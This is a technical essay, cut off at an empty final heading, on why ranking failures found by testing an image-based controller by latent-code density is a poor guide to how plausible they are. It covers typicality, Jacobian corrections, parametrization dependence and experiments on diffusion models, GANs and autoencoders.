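Information theory has a name for the region where random draws fall. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, use the standard definition, which mathematicians call weak typicality. It starts from the entropy H, the average of −log p(z) over random codes. A code belongs to the typical set if its own −log p(z) is within a chosen tolerance ε of that average:

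|−log p(z) − H| ≤ ε

For a standard Gaussian, H = (d/2) log(2πe), and the condition simplifies to

½ |‖z‖² − d| ≤ ε

The typical set is therefore a shell around the radius √d. The original definition concerns a long sequence of independent draws and divides by the length of the sequence. Nalisnick and colleagues note that a single code with independent entries can be treated as such a sequence, with d draws. Writing δ for the tolerance per entry, ε/d, the condition becomes

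|‖z‖²/d − 1| ≤ 2δ

For any fixed δ above zero, the probability of this set approaches one as d grows. With δ = 0.1 and d = 512, the set contains all codes with norms between about 20.2 and 24.8, and more than 99.8 per cent of random codes fall in it. The origin is outside the set whenever δ is less than one half.

For two-dimensional codes, the same tolerance gives a ring that contains only 15 per cent of random codes. Any set of this form that contains more than 86.5 per cent of them must include the origin, where the density is highest.

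A code can belong to the typical set and still be individually unlikely. Any exact point has probability zero under a continuous distribution, so a fair comparison uses small regions of equal size, such as cubes with sides of 0.01 around codes with 512 entries. A random code lands in the cube around the origin with probability e^−2,828, and in the cube around a code of norm √512 with probability e^−3,084. The origin's cube is more probable by a factor of e^256, as the density score indicates, but in practice a random code will never land in either. The shell contains nearly all the probability only because it contains an enormous number of such cubes.

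*A Conceptual Introduction to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2017) explains that the neighbourhood of the densest point contributes little to any average over a high-dimensional distribution. The fraction of random codes that make a controller fail is such an average, so it hardly depends on whether the controller fails at the origin, where a Gaussian is densest.

For a standard Gaussian, weak typicality depends only on the norm. A code with 512 entries that all equal 1 has norm √512, which puts it in the middle of the shell. But its entries average 1, while the entries of a random code usually average within about 0.1 of zero. A Gaussian prior favours no direction, so this code's direction is as likely as any other. The code is unusual because so few codes have such a regular pattern. Seo and colleagues found that controlling the norm was not enough for their video models, whose starting noise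 has up to 921,600 entries, so they added penalties for correlations between entries and for regular patterns in the noise.

The definition also depends on the choice of coordinates, as noted in *The typical set and its relevance to Bayesian computation*, a discussion on the forum for the statistics software Stan. If a tester converts each Gaussian entry to its percentile, the entries become uniform and every code has the same density. The entropy condition then accepts all codes, including the one at the centre, although the conversion does not change how often random draws land near that centre.

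### What the score measures

With two latent entries, density is a good measure of how unusual a code is. The density at norm r, divided by the density at the origin, is exp(−r²/2), which equals the probability that a random code has a norm greater than r. For the codes that Byun and colleagues compared, 37 per cent of random codes have a larger norm than (1, 1), and only about one in 8,100 has a larger norm than (3, 3). A tester who starts with the failures with the highest density therefore starts with the least extreme ones in this case.

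Vowels compared two outlier tests, one based on typicality and the other on distance from the mean, which orders points exactly as Gaussian density does. In two dimensions, both tests flagged almost the same outliers. In 20 dimensions, Vowels placed 15 of 1,400 points very close to the mean, where random draws almost never fall. The typicality test flagged all 15, while the distance test flagged none. Vowels suggests that points too close to the mean begin to count as outliers somewhere between 4 and 10 dimensions.

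When latent codes have hundreds of entries, density differences between ordinary codes are huge and no longer indicate rarity. For example, two failures might have 512-entry codes with norms of 22 and 23. Neither norm is unusual, since about one random code in five is shorter than 22 and three in ten are longer than 23. Yet the density at the shorter code is about six billion times as high. With two entries, a code whose density is lower than the origin's by the same factor is so long that only about one random code in six billion is longer.

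These chance differences in length can hide how rare the cause of a failure is. Suppose that only the first entry of a code affects the controller, and that this entry is 3 in one failing code and 5 in another. A value above 3 occurs about once in 740 random codes, and a value above 5 about once in 3.5 million. The first entry therefore makes the second code's log density 8 units lower. If each code also has 511 random entries, their contributions to the log density differ between the two codes with a standard deviation of 22.6 units, and the code with the rarer cause ranks first about 36 per cent of the time. With only one other entry per code, this happens less than once in 10,000 comparisons.

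Maximising the density causes a different problem because it favours codes with unusually small norms. Suppose the controller fails whenever the first of 512 entries is at least 3. The densest failing code, which reliability engineers call the design point, has 3 in that entry and zero in all the others. Its norm is 3, while the failures that random sampling finds have norms around 22.8. The design point correctly shows the cause of the failure in this example, but the search has also set the 511 irrelevant entries to zero. The generator almost never received such a short code in training, and Samuel and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion's images get worse as the norm moves away from √d.

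A low density is still a useful warning that a code is too long. A 512-entry code of norm 30 is about ten standard deviations too long, and its log density is 194 units below the average. To avoid such codes, a search can penalise distance from the shell instead of distance from the origin. Seo and colleagues include (‖z‖ − √d)² as one of their penalties, and Samuel and colleagues score a code by the chi density of its norm, which peaks at √(d−1). Plumerault and colleagues instead require ‖z‖ ≤ √d, which excludes codes that are too long but admits every code down to the origin. The first two methods keep a search near ordinary lengths, but they are no better than density for ranking the failures found there, because they too give all codes of equal norm the same score.

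## From the density of a code to the density of an image

The scores described so far measure the density of the latent code, but the controller receives an image. The density of the image G(z) depends on p(z) and on how far apart the generator places the images of neighbouring codes. If those images are nearly identical, the codes' probability is concentrated in a small region of image space, so the density there is higher than if the images differed widely.

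### A generator with one code entry

Suppose a generator turns one standard Gaussian number z into one brightness value G(z), which always rises with z. The slope of G is 1 at z = 0 and 0.1 at z = 2.

Codes in an interval of width 0.01 around z = 0 have a total probability of about 0.0040. The generator maps them to a brightness interval that is also 0.01 wide, so the density of the image is 0.40. Around z = 2, an interval of the same width has a probability of 0.00054, but the generator maps it to a brightness interval 0.001 wide, so the density of the image is 0.54. The image from z = 2 therefore has a higher density than the image from z = 0, even though the density of its code is about one seventh as high.

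In general, the density of the image is p(z) divided by the absolute slope of G at z.

### Stretching in many directions

With many code entries and many pixels, a matrix called the Jacobian, J, replaces the slope. The number in its row i and column j is the rate at which pixel i changes when code entry j changes. A tiny cube of codes becomes a tiny slanted box of images. If the generator is invertible, J is square and the absolute value of its determinant is the volume of the box divided by that of the cube. Writing p_X for the image density, the change-of-variables formula is

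log p_X(G(z)) = log p(z) − log |det J|

A generator with fewer latent variables than pixels has more rows than columns in J, so J has no determinant. The matrix JᵀJ does have one, and its square root is the factor by which the generator enlarges d-dimensional volume:

log p_X(G(z)) = log p(z) − ½ log det(JᵀJ)

The same factor is the product of the singular values of J, which measure how much the generator stretches d perpendicular directions in the latent space. The taxiing generator has two latent variables. If it stretches the latent space by a factor of 3 in one direction and 0.5 in the other, areas grow by a factor of 1.5 and the log density of the image is 0.41 lower than that of the code. Katz and colleagues used a uniform prior, so for a given vehicle state only this stretching changes the image density. The Jacobian also depends on the state, so in closed loop a tester would have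 to recompute the correction for every image.

The formula requires a smooth generator with a full-rank Jacobian, a condition stated in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026). Full rank means that no direction in the latent space is squeezed to nothing. Different codes must also give different images, since otherwise the densities of all codes that share an image have to be added up. The formula gives a density per unit of area on the surface of images that the generator can make. Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues explain in *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) that integrating such a density over ordinary pixel space gives zero, because the surface has no volume there. A tester therefore cannot compare this density with one from a generator that has a different number of latent variables.

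### The same images from different codes

As described earlier, converting each Gaussian entry of a code to its percentile with the cumulative distribution function gives every code the same density. If a tester then puts the reverse conversion in front of the generator, the combined generator makes the same images with the same frequencies, and the controller fails on the same ones, but the score no longer ranks any failure above another. The image densities don't change, because the change in the Jacobian cancels the change in the prior.

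Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, use this argument against programs that flag low-density inputs as unusual. They assume a perfect density model, so the problem does not come from poor training. They also prove that a change of coordinates can produce almost any ranking. Given a desired score s that is continuous and stays above some positive number, they rescale one coordinate so that its slope at each point is p/s, where p is the old density. The new density is p divided by that slope, which equals s.

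Engineers nearly always use a standard Gaussian prior, so a tester might propose to rank only codes of that kind. This does not settle the ranking either. With two entries, exp(−r²/2) is the probability that a random code is longer than r. Keep the direction of every code but change its norm from r to r′, where

exp(−r′²/2) = 1 − exp(−r²/2)

This change makes short codes long and long codes short. The probability on the right is still uniform between 0 and 1 for random codes, so the new codes also follow a standard Gaussian. The density of the code originally at (1, 1) rises from 0.0585 to 0.101, and that of the code originally at (3, 3) rises from 0.0000196 to 0.159. The second code now has the higher density, although the prior and the distribution of images are the same.

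This map is discontinuous at the origin. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for codes with at least two entries, a continuous map can also swap the densities of any two codes while leaving the prior unchanged. They convert the codes to uniform coordinates, rotate a region around the midpoint of the two codes, and convert back. The rotation is half a turn where the two codes lie and decreases towards the region's edge. The ranking by p(z) is therefore a property of the parametrization, the way a generator assigns codes to images, and not of the distribution of images.

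Image density depends on how the camera records brightness, though not on the choice of codes. In the one-entry example, suppose the camera's software doubles the contrast around the brightness G(2) and leaves the contrast around G(0) unchanged. The density at G(2) then falls from 0.54 to 0.27, below the 0.40 at G(0). In Le Lan and Dinh's example with coloured pixels, near-black pixels are about a thousand times as common as white ones, but both have a density of about 0.001 because the near-black values occupy a thousand times the volume. One shade of dark grey has a density of 0.0001, so a density test would flag the grey pixels, while a person looking at the picture would probably pick out the white ones.

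A ratio of two densities does not depend on the choice of coordinates, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. Le Lan and Dinh recommend such ratios for detecting anomalies, but the tester must choose the second density, for instance by guessing how anomalies are distributed. Importance sampling, a method of estimating the probability of rare failures, also uses a density ratio, so it does not depend on the coordinates either.

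### Whether training settles the ranking

Engineers don't deliberately scramble a generator's codes. Training tends to produce smooth generators, and with a smooth generator, ranking images by p(z) might give nearly the same order as ranking them by image density.

The training objective often gives no reason to expect this. A GAN's discriminator receives only images, and the standard objective for a normalizing flow depends only on image density, so the swaps described above change neither objective's value. Any preference must come from the network's structure and the way training adjusts its weights. A variational autoencoder's encoder, however, usually has to map each image to a simple Gaussian over codes, which would be difficult in a badly twisted latent space.

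Measurements on variational autoencoders give the idea some support. *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (2017) found that models of faces and house numbers had surprisingly little curvature, so straight lines in the latent space stayed close to the shortest paths along the surface of images. If a generator preserved all distances up to a constant factor, the Jacobian correction would be the same for every code and p(z) would rank images correctly. But small departures from this add up over many dimensions. For a code with 512 entries, stretching that is 5 per cent stronger in every direction lowers the log density of the image by 25, while the standard deviation of the log prior density across random codes is only 16. Stretching also varies in practice. *Latent Geometry and Memorization in Generative Models* (2017) found that the singular values in a well-trained network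 decayed at different rates near four training examples from different classes.

Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2025), in *Devil is in the Details*, tested this more directly on diffusion models. They drew random codes and calculated whether moving each one slightly towards the origin would raise the density of its image. It would for 97 per cent of codes in a model of CIFAR-10 photographs, and for all the codes they tried in EDM2, a larger model that works on compressed images. This is good evidence that shortening a code usually raises the density of both the code and its image. However, the test compares each code only with a shorter copy of itself, while the codes of the failures on a tester's list point in different directions.

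Even the narrower claim has exceptions. Karczewski and colleagues constructed a two-dimensional distribution from three Gaussian clusters, in which lengthening one code by 22 per cent lowered the density of its output but lengthening another by the same factor raised it. They also found that EDM2 gives clearly different densities to different image classes, such as foxes and whistles. All classes share the same prior over codes, so the difference must come from the stretching.

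In *Geometric Decoupling*, Liang, Chen and Lai (2026) studied text-to-image models that run diffusion on compressed codes. They used the same random seeds to generate ordinary images and images unlike the training data, such as ones with structural errors. Their measure of stretching, the term ½ log det(JᵀJ) restricted to a few random directions, was abnormally high for the unusual images. Because the seed fixes the starting noise, two images generated from the same seed would have the same prior density.

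Training therefore rules out the most contrived parametrizations. It makes p(z) a fair guide to how image density changes when a search shortens one code, but there is little evidence that p(z) reliably ranks two unrelated failures by image density.

### Polarity sampling

In *Polarity Sampling*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk used the Jacobian to control which images a trained generator produces. Many image generators are exactly or nearly piecewise linear. They divide the latent space into regions and, within each region, multiply the code by a fixed matrix A and add a constant. With a uniform prior, the image density in a region is proportional to 1/√det(AᵀA). The method draws a large number of codes, computes the product of A's singular values at each, and resamples the codes with weights equal to that product raised to a power ρ, the polarity.

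At ρ = 0 the weights are equal and the generator behaves as usual. At ρ = 1 the weights cancel the stretching, so the images are spread evenly over the surface. Negative values favour the densest images, and values above 1 favour the least dense.

The effect is large. The supplement to *Polarity Sampling* (2022) reports precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall, the share of real images that the generator can approximate. For a GAN trained on celebrity faces, the results were:

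| Polarity ρ | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.48 |

In this GAN, strongly stretched codes more often produced images unlike real ones, so the correction that p(z) omits is informative about image quality. The supplement also reports a test of the method on a variational autoencoder, whose likelihood can be estimated separately. As ρ rose from −5 to 5, the negative log-likelihood of the images rose from 0.030 to 0.051 bits per dimension, as the theory predicts.

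Image density would still be a doubtful plausibility score. Humayun and colleagues found that the densest images from BigGAN tended to lose their backgrounds, while those from a model of animal faces had smoother textures. They also found that a model of coloured digits mostly produced the digit 1, which varies least in shape. Image density could therefore rank a bare runway above one with skid marks or puddles because the bare runway has less detail, even if marked runways are more common. Density also describes only what the generator learned. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) notes that a related method, which samples evenly from the surface of images, assumes that the generator has approximated the true surface well enough.

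### What a tester can compute

The amount of computation the correction takes depends on the kind of generator. Normalizing flows are the easiest, because their designers choose layers with simple determinants. *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (Kruse, Tzikas et al., 2025) describes flows trained for failure testing. Each layer splits its input in two, changes one part and leaves the other as it is. The log-determinants of the layers add up to that of the whole flow, so computing the exact density takes little more computation than running the network. These flows modelled the states of simulated vehicles, each described by at most 12 numbers, rather than images.

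For a diffusion model run as a probability flow ODE, the log density changes along the path from noise to image according to

d log p_t(x_t)/dt = −div u_t(x_t)

where u_t is the velocity at which the model moves the partly denoised image x_t. The divergence, div u_t, adds up how strongly each pixel's velocity depends on that pixel's own value. Computing it exactly would take about one derivative calculation per pixel value at every step, or 216,000 for the original taxiing images. Karczewski and colleagues instead use Hutchinson's trick, which multiplies the Jacobian of u_t on both sides by one random vector of plus and minus ones. The result is correct on average and needs only one such calculation per step, but it is noisy.

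If the diffusion runs on compressed codes, the tester also needs to correct the density for the decoder that turns them into pixels. Liang and colleagues call the full Jacobian of such a model intractable. They choose a small set of random directions, nudge the code along each, and rerun the generator to measure the stretching in only those directions.

A variational autoencoder gives a lower bound on the image density. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues prove that densities in pixel space become numerically unstable when the data lie on a surface of much lower dimension. A model can keep raising its likelihood by concentrating probability in an ever thinner layer around that surface, where the density grows without limit.

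For GANs, automatic differentiation gives J directly. The *Polarity Sampling* supplement reports about 5 seconds per code for StyleGAN2, 6 for BigGAN and 20 for NVAE, a large variational autoencoder. Processing 250,000 StyleGAN2 codes took 14 days. At the StyleGAN2 rate, a tester could rank 100 failures in about eight minutes, and a generator as small as the taxiing one would take negligible time.

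Accuracy is a greater obstacle than time. *Analyzing the Latent Space of GAN through Local Dimension Estimation* (2022) found that the smallest singular value of a GAN's mapping from codes to an intermediate latent space was about a billionth of the largest. Single-precision arithmetic keeps only about seven significant digits, so values that small may be mostly rounding error. Yet each one lowers the log-determinant by about as much as a value a billion times the largest would raise it. Humayun and colleagues keep only the 30 to 100 largest singular values, arguing that the smallest hardly vary between codes. Where they do vary, a ranking based only on the largest values can differ from the true ranking by image density.

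## What happens to the image as the norm changes

Ranking failures by density amounts to ranking them by norm, so it is useful only if a code's norm affects how believable its image is. The effect depends on the kind of generator. As the norm shrinks, images from the diffusion model Stable Diffusion break down, GAN images often become cleaner but more alike, and variational autoencoder images tend to blur.

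### Diffusion models

Samuel and colleagues changed the norm of Stable Diffusion codes, which have 16,384 entries and a usual norm close to 128, while keeping their direction fixed. They generated images for categories in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and measured image quality by accuracy and Fréchet inception distance (FID). Accuracy is the share of images in which a separate classifier recognised the requested object. FID compares the mean and spread of neural network features from generated and real images, and is lower when the two sets are more alike. Both measures were best near a norm of 128 and got worse on either side. Samuel and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of norms used in training.

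In another experiment, the researchers took between 3 and 25 photographs from one category, found the code of each by running the generator backwards, and averaged the codes. Averaging reduces the norm because entries with opposite signs partly cancel. The classifier did not recognise the right object in any of the images generated from these averages. When the researchers rescaled the averages to the usual norm without changing their direction, accuracy rose to 28 per cent and FID improved from 54.9 to 37.0.

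Codes on the line between just two photographs' codes also gave zero accuracy. The midpoint of two codes with the usual norm and unrelated directions has a norm of 90.5. Its log density is 4,096 units above that of a typical code, so ranking by density would place these unrecognisable images far ahead of any image made from a random code.

Restoring the norm only partly fixed the images. Samuel and colleagues also searched for a central code that could be joined to the photographs' codes by paths along which the norm stays close to typical. This method raised accuracy to 67 per cent and lowered FID to 5.5. The stretched averages did much worse even though they had the most common norm, so their direction must have mattered too.

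### The truncation trick in GANs

GANs can behave quite differently. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, introduced BigGAN and a sampling method called the truncation trick. They trained the generator on ordinary Gaussian codes, but to produce images they redrew every entry whose magnitude exceeded a chosen threshold until it fell within the limit.

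Truncating a latent code, which means redrawing any entry whose magnitude exceeds a threshold, lowers its norm. The BigGAN model for 128 by 128 pixel images uses codes with 120 entries, whose norm is usually about 11.0. A threshold of 2 lowers the typical norm to 9.6, a threshold of 1 to 5.9 and a threshold of 0.5 to 3.1. As the threshold falls, individual images improve, but images of the same category look more alike.

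Brock and colleagues measured this trade-off with FID and the Inception Score. The Inception Score is high when a classifier confidently recognises the images, and it does not fall when all images of a category look the same. But FID gets worse when the images lose variety. The table gives their results for BigGAN and a deeper version, both at 128 by 128 pixels.

| Truncation | BigGAN: FID | BigGAN: Inception Score | Deeper version: FID | Deeper version: Inception Score |
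|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7 | 98.8 | 5.7 | 124.5 |
| Set for the best FID | 7.7 | 126.5 | 6.3 | 148.1 |
| Set to match the Inception Score of real photographs | 9.6 | 166.3 | 7.4 | 166.5 |
| Set for the highest Inception Score | 25 | 206 | 25 | 253 |

For BigGAN, mild truncation improved both measures. The deeper version had a better FID with no truncation than at the setting listed as its best. Under the strongest truncation, the classifier recognised generated images more confidently than real photographs, while FID roughly tripled or quadrupled. A code with a small norm therefore tends to give a standard example of its category, with less variation than real photographs. In a runway generator, the lost variation could include the skid marks and puddles that a tester wants to find.

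Truncation also fails for many GANs. Some of the larger models that Brock and colleagues trained produced oversaturated images from truncated codes. Truncation worked for only 16 per cent of their models at first, and for 60 per cent when they added a training penalty that makes the generator smoother. They also trained BigGAN on JFT-300M, a more varied collection of 292 million images. The Inception Score usually peaked at a truncation value between 0.5 and 1 on JFT-300M, but near zero on ImageNet. They suspect that the reason is partly the variety within each JFT-300M category and partly the many images that show several objects at different scales. Road scenes also show several objects at different scales, so a generator of road scenes might respond to truncation in the same way.

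These experiments compare whole sets of codes with very different norms. About 95 per cent of random 120-entry codes have norms between 9.5 and 12.4, and a threshold of 1 produces codes with norms far below that range. The results support the idea that GAN codes with very small norms often give clean images. They do not show that a failure with a norm of 10.5 is more believable than one with a norm of 11.5, the kind of comparison a tester would make after random sampling.

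### Why autoencoders blur

A variational autoencoder's encoder maps each training image to a range of codes, so several images can lead to the same code, and the decoder cannot tell which of them it came from. Training rewards a small squared error between the decoded image and the original. The output with the smallest expected error is a weighted average of the possible images:

G(z) = Σ q(z | x_i) x_i / Σ q(z | x_i)

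Here x_i is a training image, q(z | x_i) is the encoder's density at the code z for that image, and the sums run over all training images.

Suppose a code has one entry and there are two training images of a runway. The first shows a painted dash, and the encoder centres its codes on 1. The second shows a gap between dashes, and its codes are centred on −1. Both sets of codes have a standard deviation of 0.5. A certain pixel has brightness 1 in the first image and 0 in the second. At z = 1, the first image has about 3,000 times the weight of the second, so the pixel is almost fully white. At z = 0, where the prior density is highest, the two images have equal weight and the pixel is mid-grey. The result is a faint grey dash that appears in neither training image.

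With more images and more entries in the code, the encoded images surround the origin. One image usually dominates the average near its own code, but many images may have similar weights near the origin. A real decoder only approximates the formula. If the code has hundreds of entries, the decoder also receives almost no codes near the origin during training, so its output there is extrapolated from codes much farther out.

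The experimental evidence for this is weaker than for diffusion models and GANs. In *Regularising Inverse Problems with Generative Machine Learning Models*, Duff, Campbell and Ehrhardt (2021) trained an autoencoder, a variational autoencoder and a GAN with the same generator network on handwritten digits and simple pictures of a circle and a rectangle, using codes of 8 and 10 entries. They then moved in straight lines between the codes of three test images. The variational autoencoder's images changed smoothly but were blurry along the way. The GAN's images were sharper, but some contained no rectangle.

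Points between two codes are usually closer to the origin than the codes are, so the blur fits the explanation above. But Duff and colleagues judged the blur by eye and did not vary the norm separately. They also decoded codes far outside the prior's usual range and got images that did not resemble the training data. This agrees with the earlier point that a very low density is a useful warning.

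Blending could also account for some of the traffic-sign failures that Speth and colleagues found close to the origin. If their decoder mixed several signs there, some of the images the classifier got wrong may have had no correct answer.

### Codes with an ordinary norm and a broken image

A latent vector with a typical norm can still produce an unusable image. *Linear Combinations of Latents in Generative Models* (Bodin, Stere and colleagues, 2024) shows this on a version of Stable Diffusion with 36,864 latent entries and on Stable Diffusion 3, which has 147,456. Stable Diffusion 3 uses flow matching, a method that trains a network to move random vectors towards images along a continuous path.

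For each model, Bodin and colleagues first rescaled a random code very slightly to the most likely norm. Both models still produced realistic images. They then used a code with the same norm whose entries were all equal, and both models failed. The two codes have the same prior density, so ranking by density or norm could not separate them.

They report that the all-zero code also produced a failed image with the diffusion model, even though that code has the highest possible score. In the version with 36,864 entries, the code's log density is −33,875, compared with about −52,300 for a typical random code.

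Bodin and colleagues recommend checking whether the entries of a code look like independent draws from a Gaussian. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this by comparing the share of entries below each value with the share a Gaussian predicts, and measuring the largest gap. It separated every kind of faulty code they tried from random ones. However, the result doesn't depend on the order of the entries. Sorting a random code's entries from smallest to largest would leave the result unchanged, although random codes are practically never sorted.

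Some codes pass tests of this kind and still give bad images. In *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-Guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search*, Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues (2023) started from random codes and searched for a small change, at most 1 per entry, that would make the generator fail. Several image classifiers guided the search by estimating whether the requested object was present, and people then checked the images.

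The researchers counted a code as an outlier if its entries failed a test for a Gaussian distribution at the 5 per cent level, or if their mean or variance was too high. About one in twenty genuinely random codes fails the Gaussian test by chance.

| Generator | Searches with a failure confirmed by people | Outliers among the codes found |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 80.7% | 12.7% |
| DeepFloyd | 74.6% | 14.1% |
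| GLIDE | 88.9% | 8.6% |
| StyleGAN-XL | 85.0% | 7.4% |

The first three generators are diffusion models and StyleGAN-XL is a GAN, so the problem is not limited to one family. A simpler gradient search on Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced confirmed failures in only 12.5 per cent of cases, and 75 per cent of its codes were outliers. The search method therefore strongly affects whether a tester gets unusual codes.

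Some of the failing codes gave distorted images. Liu and colleagues tested whether these were isolated points by widening the range of each entry around a failing code until the code became an outlier or the image no longer failed. They found connected regions in which every code they sampled gave a similar distortion, even when they changed the text prompt.

They conclude that random sampling can reach these regions with meaningful probability, but connectedness alone does not show this. If a connected region allowed each of 16,384 entries to take 99 per cent of its usual values, a random code would fall inside it with probability 0.99^16,384, or about 3 × 10^−72. Their report that ordinary random sampling also produced distorted images is better evidence.

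Other codes gave natural-looking images that lacked the requested object. Among categories the search identified as fragile, this happened for 2.7 per cent of random codes in Stable Diffusion 2.1, 9.2 per cent in version 1.5 and 50.5 per cent in GLIDE. A similar fault could mislead someone testing a controller. If a conditional generator is given the state "two metres left of the centreline" but draws the view from the centreline, a controller that reads the image correctly will appear to be wrong by two metres. The image may look real and its code may have an ordinary plausibility score.

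### Direction in flow-matching models

Newer generators still use a prior that has this issue. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) describes both diffusion and flow-matching models as starting from a standard Gaussian. However, researchers have recently paid more attention to the direction of the starting code.

Lee, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Is There a Better Source Distribution than Gaussian?*, tested flow-matching models on CIFAR-10 and on 64×64-pixel ImageNet images. In these models the code has as many entries as the image has pixel values, so their directions can be compared. The researchers looked for directions with few or no training images, then drew Gaussian codes as usual but rejected those that pointed too strongly in one of these directions.

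A Gaussian code's norm is independent of its direction, so this filter doesn't change the distribution of norms. The accepted codes therefore have the same distribution of density scores as all random codes, yet FID improved. The table shows results for two different numbers of steps from noise to image. The CIFAR-10 models differ in whether training pairs each code with a random image or a nearby one.

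| Model | Steps | FID, all codes | FID, filtered codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random pairing | 5 | 34.49 | 28.78 |
| CIFAR-10, random pairing | 100 | 4.35 | 3.97 |
| CIFAR-10, nearby pairing | 5 | 19.80 | 17.24 |
| CIFAR-10, nearby pairing | 100 | 4.40 | 4.15 |
| ImageNet, nearby pairing | 5 | 53.95 | 49.56 |
| ImageNet, nearby pairing | 100 | 9.10 | 8.78 |

The gains at 100 steps are modest, but on CIFAR-10 they are several times larger than the variation between repeated runs. Lee, Kim and Lee attribute them to the network's training paths. Few of these paths pass through regions far from any image, so the network learns less accurately how to move a code from those regions towards an image.

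The researchers also found that the difference in norm between codes and images makes training harder. A CIFAR-10 image has an average norm of 27.2 with pixel values scaled to between −1 and 1, while a starting code has a norm of about 55.4. The network must learn to halve the norm as well as form the picture. When the researchers enlarged the training images to match the codes, FID with random pairing improved from 4.35 to 3.79 at 100 steps but worsened from 34.49 to 52.20 at five. This suggests why a flow-matching model might handle unusually short or long codes badly, but the researchers did not test such codes on a trained model.

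### Real photographs with unusual codes

Density can also give a real photograph a low score. Sánchez-Martín, Olmos and Perez-Cruz (2019), in *Improved BiGAN training with marginal likelihood equalization*, studied a GAN with an added encoder, which finds a code for any image. Its codes had 256 entries, so the norm of a random code was about 16. They encoded 45,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and found that many of the codes had norms outside the usual range, typically well above 16.

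For instance, a photograph whose code has a norm of 20 would score 72 units below a typical random code. A tester who used the density score would reject this real image as implausible.

The unusual norms came from how the networks were trained, not from the photographs. Sánchez-Martín and colleagues added a penalty on (‖E(x)‖ − √d)², where E(x) is the encoder's code for image x. After retraining, the codes for the same photographs had ordinary norms, and their density scores had changed although the pictures had not. This is a practical case of the dependence on parametrization that Le Lan and Dinh describe.

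The problem does not appear in every model. Duff and colleagues searched for the latent codes of test images in their small variational autoencoder and GAN. When plotted in two dimensions, these codes matched random draws from the prior well.

In diffusion models, how ordinary a code looks also depends on how it was recovered. Bodin and colleagues ran the generator backwards on 200 ImageNet photographs. With few steps, most of the resulting codes failed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test with p-values of 10^−50 or less. The p-value is the probability that a random code would deviate at least as much. More steps usually gave more ordinary codes and more accurate reconstructions, but many codes that reproduced their photograph closely still had extremely low p-values.

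When the researchers made images from points between two codes that had failed the test, the results were often poor, even if each code reproduced its own photograph well. This matters to a tester who encodes a recorded camera image and then changes the code slightly to look for failures. The recorded image is real whatever its score, but if its code is unusual, it is less safe to assume that nearby codes also give realistic images.

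### What a high or low score means

A tester can judge whether a score is unusual by comparing it with the scores of random codes. For Stable Diffusion codes with 16,384 entries, log densities have a standard deviation of about 91, so nearly all random codes score within 272 units of the average. For BigGAN codes with 120 entries, nearly all score within about 23 units of the average. Outside these ranges, the meaning of a score depends on the generator.

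| Generator | Score far above the usual range | Score far below the usual range |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | The code is too short and the image is probably poor | The code is too long and the image is probably poor |
| Flow-matching model | The model has had no training on such a code, so the image needs checking | The model has had no training on such a code, so the image needs checking |
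| GAN | The image is often clean but lacks variety; some models produce oversaturated images | The image may be unrealistic, unless the code came from encoding a photograph |
| Variational autoencoder | The image may be a blurred mixture of several training images | The image may be unrecognisable |

Within the usual range, none of these experiments gives a tester a reason to examine the failure with the higher score first.

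## Why the densest images are blurred

The densest images that researchers have found in diffusion models are blurred, cartoon-like or blank, and ordinary sharp pictures have far lower densities. Image density may therefore be no better than code density as a plausibility score, even though only code density depends on how a generator assigns codes to images.

### A sampler that seeks high density

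Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, searched diffusion models for their densest images. At each step, the usual random sampler moves the partly denoised image in a direction that the network computes, then adds a little fresh noise. Karczewski and colleagues sample normally up to a chosen point, where the picture is still partly noise. From there they keep the movement but leave out the fresh noise, so the image y follows

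dy/ds = f(s) y − g(s)² ∇ log p_s(y)

Here s runs from the chosen point down to zero, p_s is the density of images with the noise level at s, and f and g describe how training adds noise. The probability flow ODE has the same form but half the gradient term, so the new sampler moves towards high density twice as strongly.

If the training images followed a Gaussian distribution, this rule would lead almost exactly to the densest image consistent with the partly noised picture. For real images, it only approximates the exact rule, which requires inverting a matrix with one row for every pixel value. Each step of the exact rule would take at least 6,000 times as much computation as one run of the network for CIFAR-10 photographs, and about 400,000 times as much for images of 256 by 256 pixels.

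The shortcut still finds very dense images. On CIFAR-10, the researchers compared its results with 512 ordinary completions of the same partly noised picture. At every noise level they tried, the shortcut's image had a higher density given that picture than any of the 512.

The image's appearance depends on when the sampler stops adding noise. Stopping early, while the picture is mostly noise, tends to give a blank image. Stopping midway gives something like a cartoon drawing, even though the training data contained no cartoons. Stopping late gives a blurred photograph.

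The table gives the average negative log density in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ of the density, divided by the number of pixel values. Lower numbers mean higher density, and they can be negative because a density can exceed one.

| Training images | Ordinary samples | Densest samples found |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 4.44 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet, 64 by 64 pixels | 3.16 | −2.74 |
| Faces, 256 by 256 pixels | 1.01 | −4.01 |
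| Churches, 256 by 256 pixels | 0.77 | −1.15 |

A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 pixel values. For faces, the gap of 5.02 bits per dimension therefore corresponds to a density ratio of about 10^297,000. Density varies much less among ordinary samples, with a standard deviation of 0.41 bits per dimension, so ranking by image density would put these unrealistic faces ahead of practically every ordinary one.

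### Blur, detail and file size

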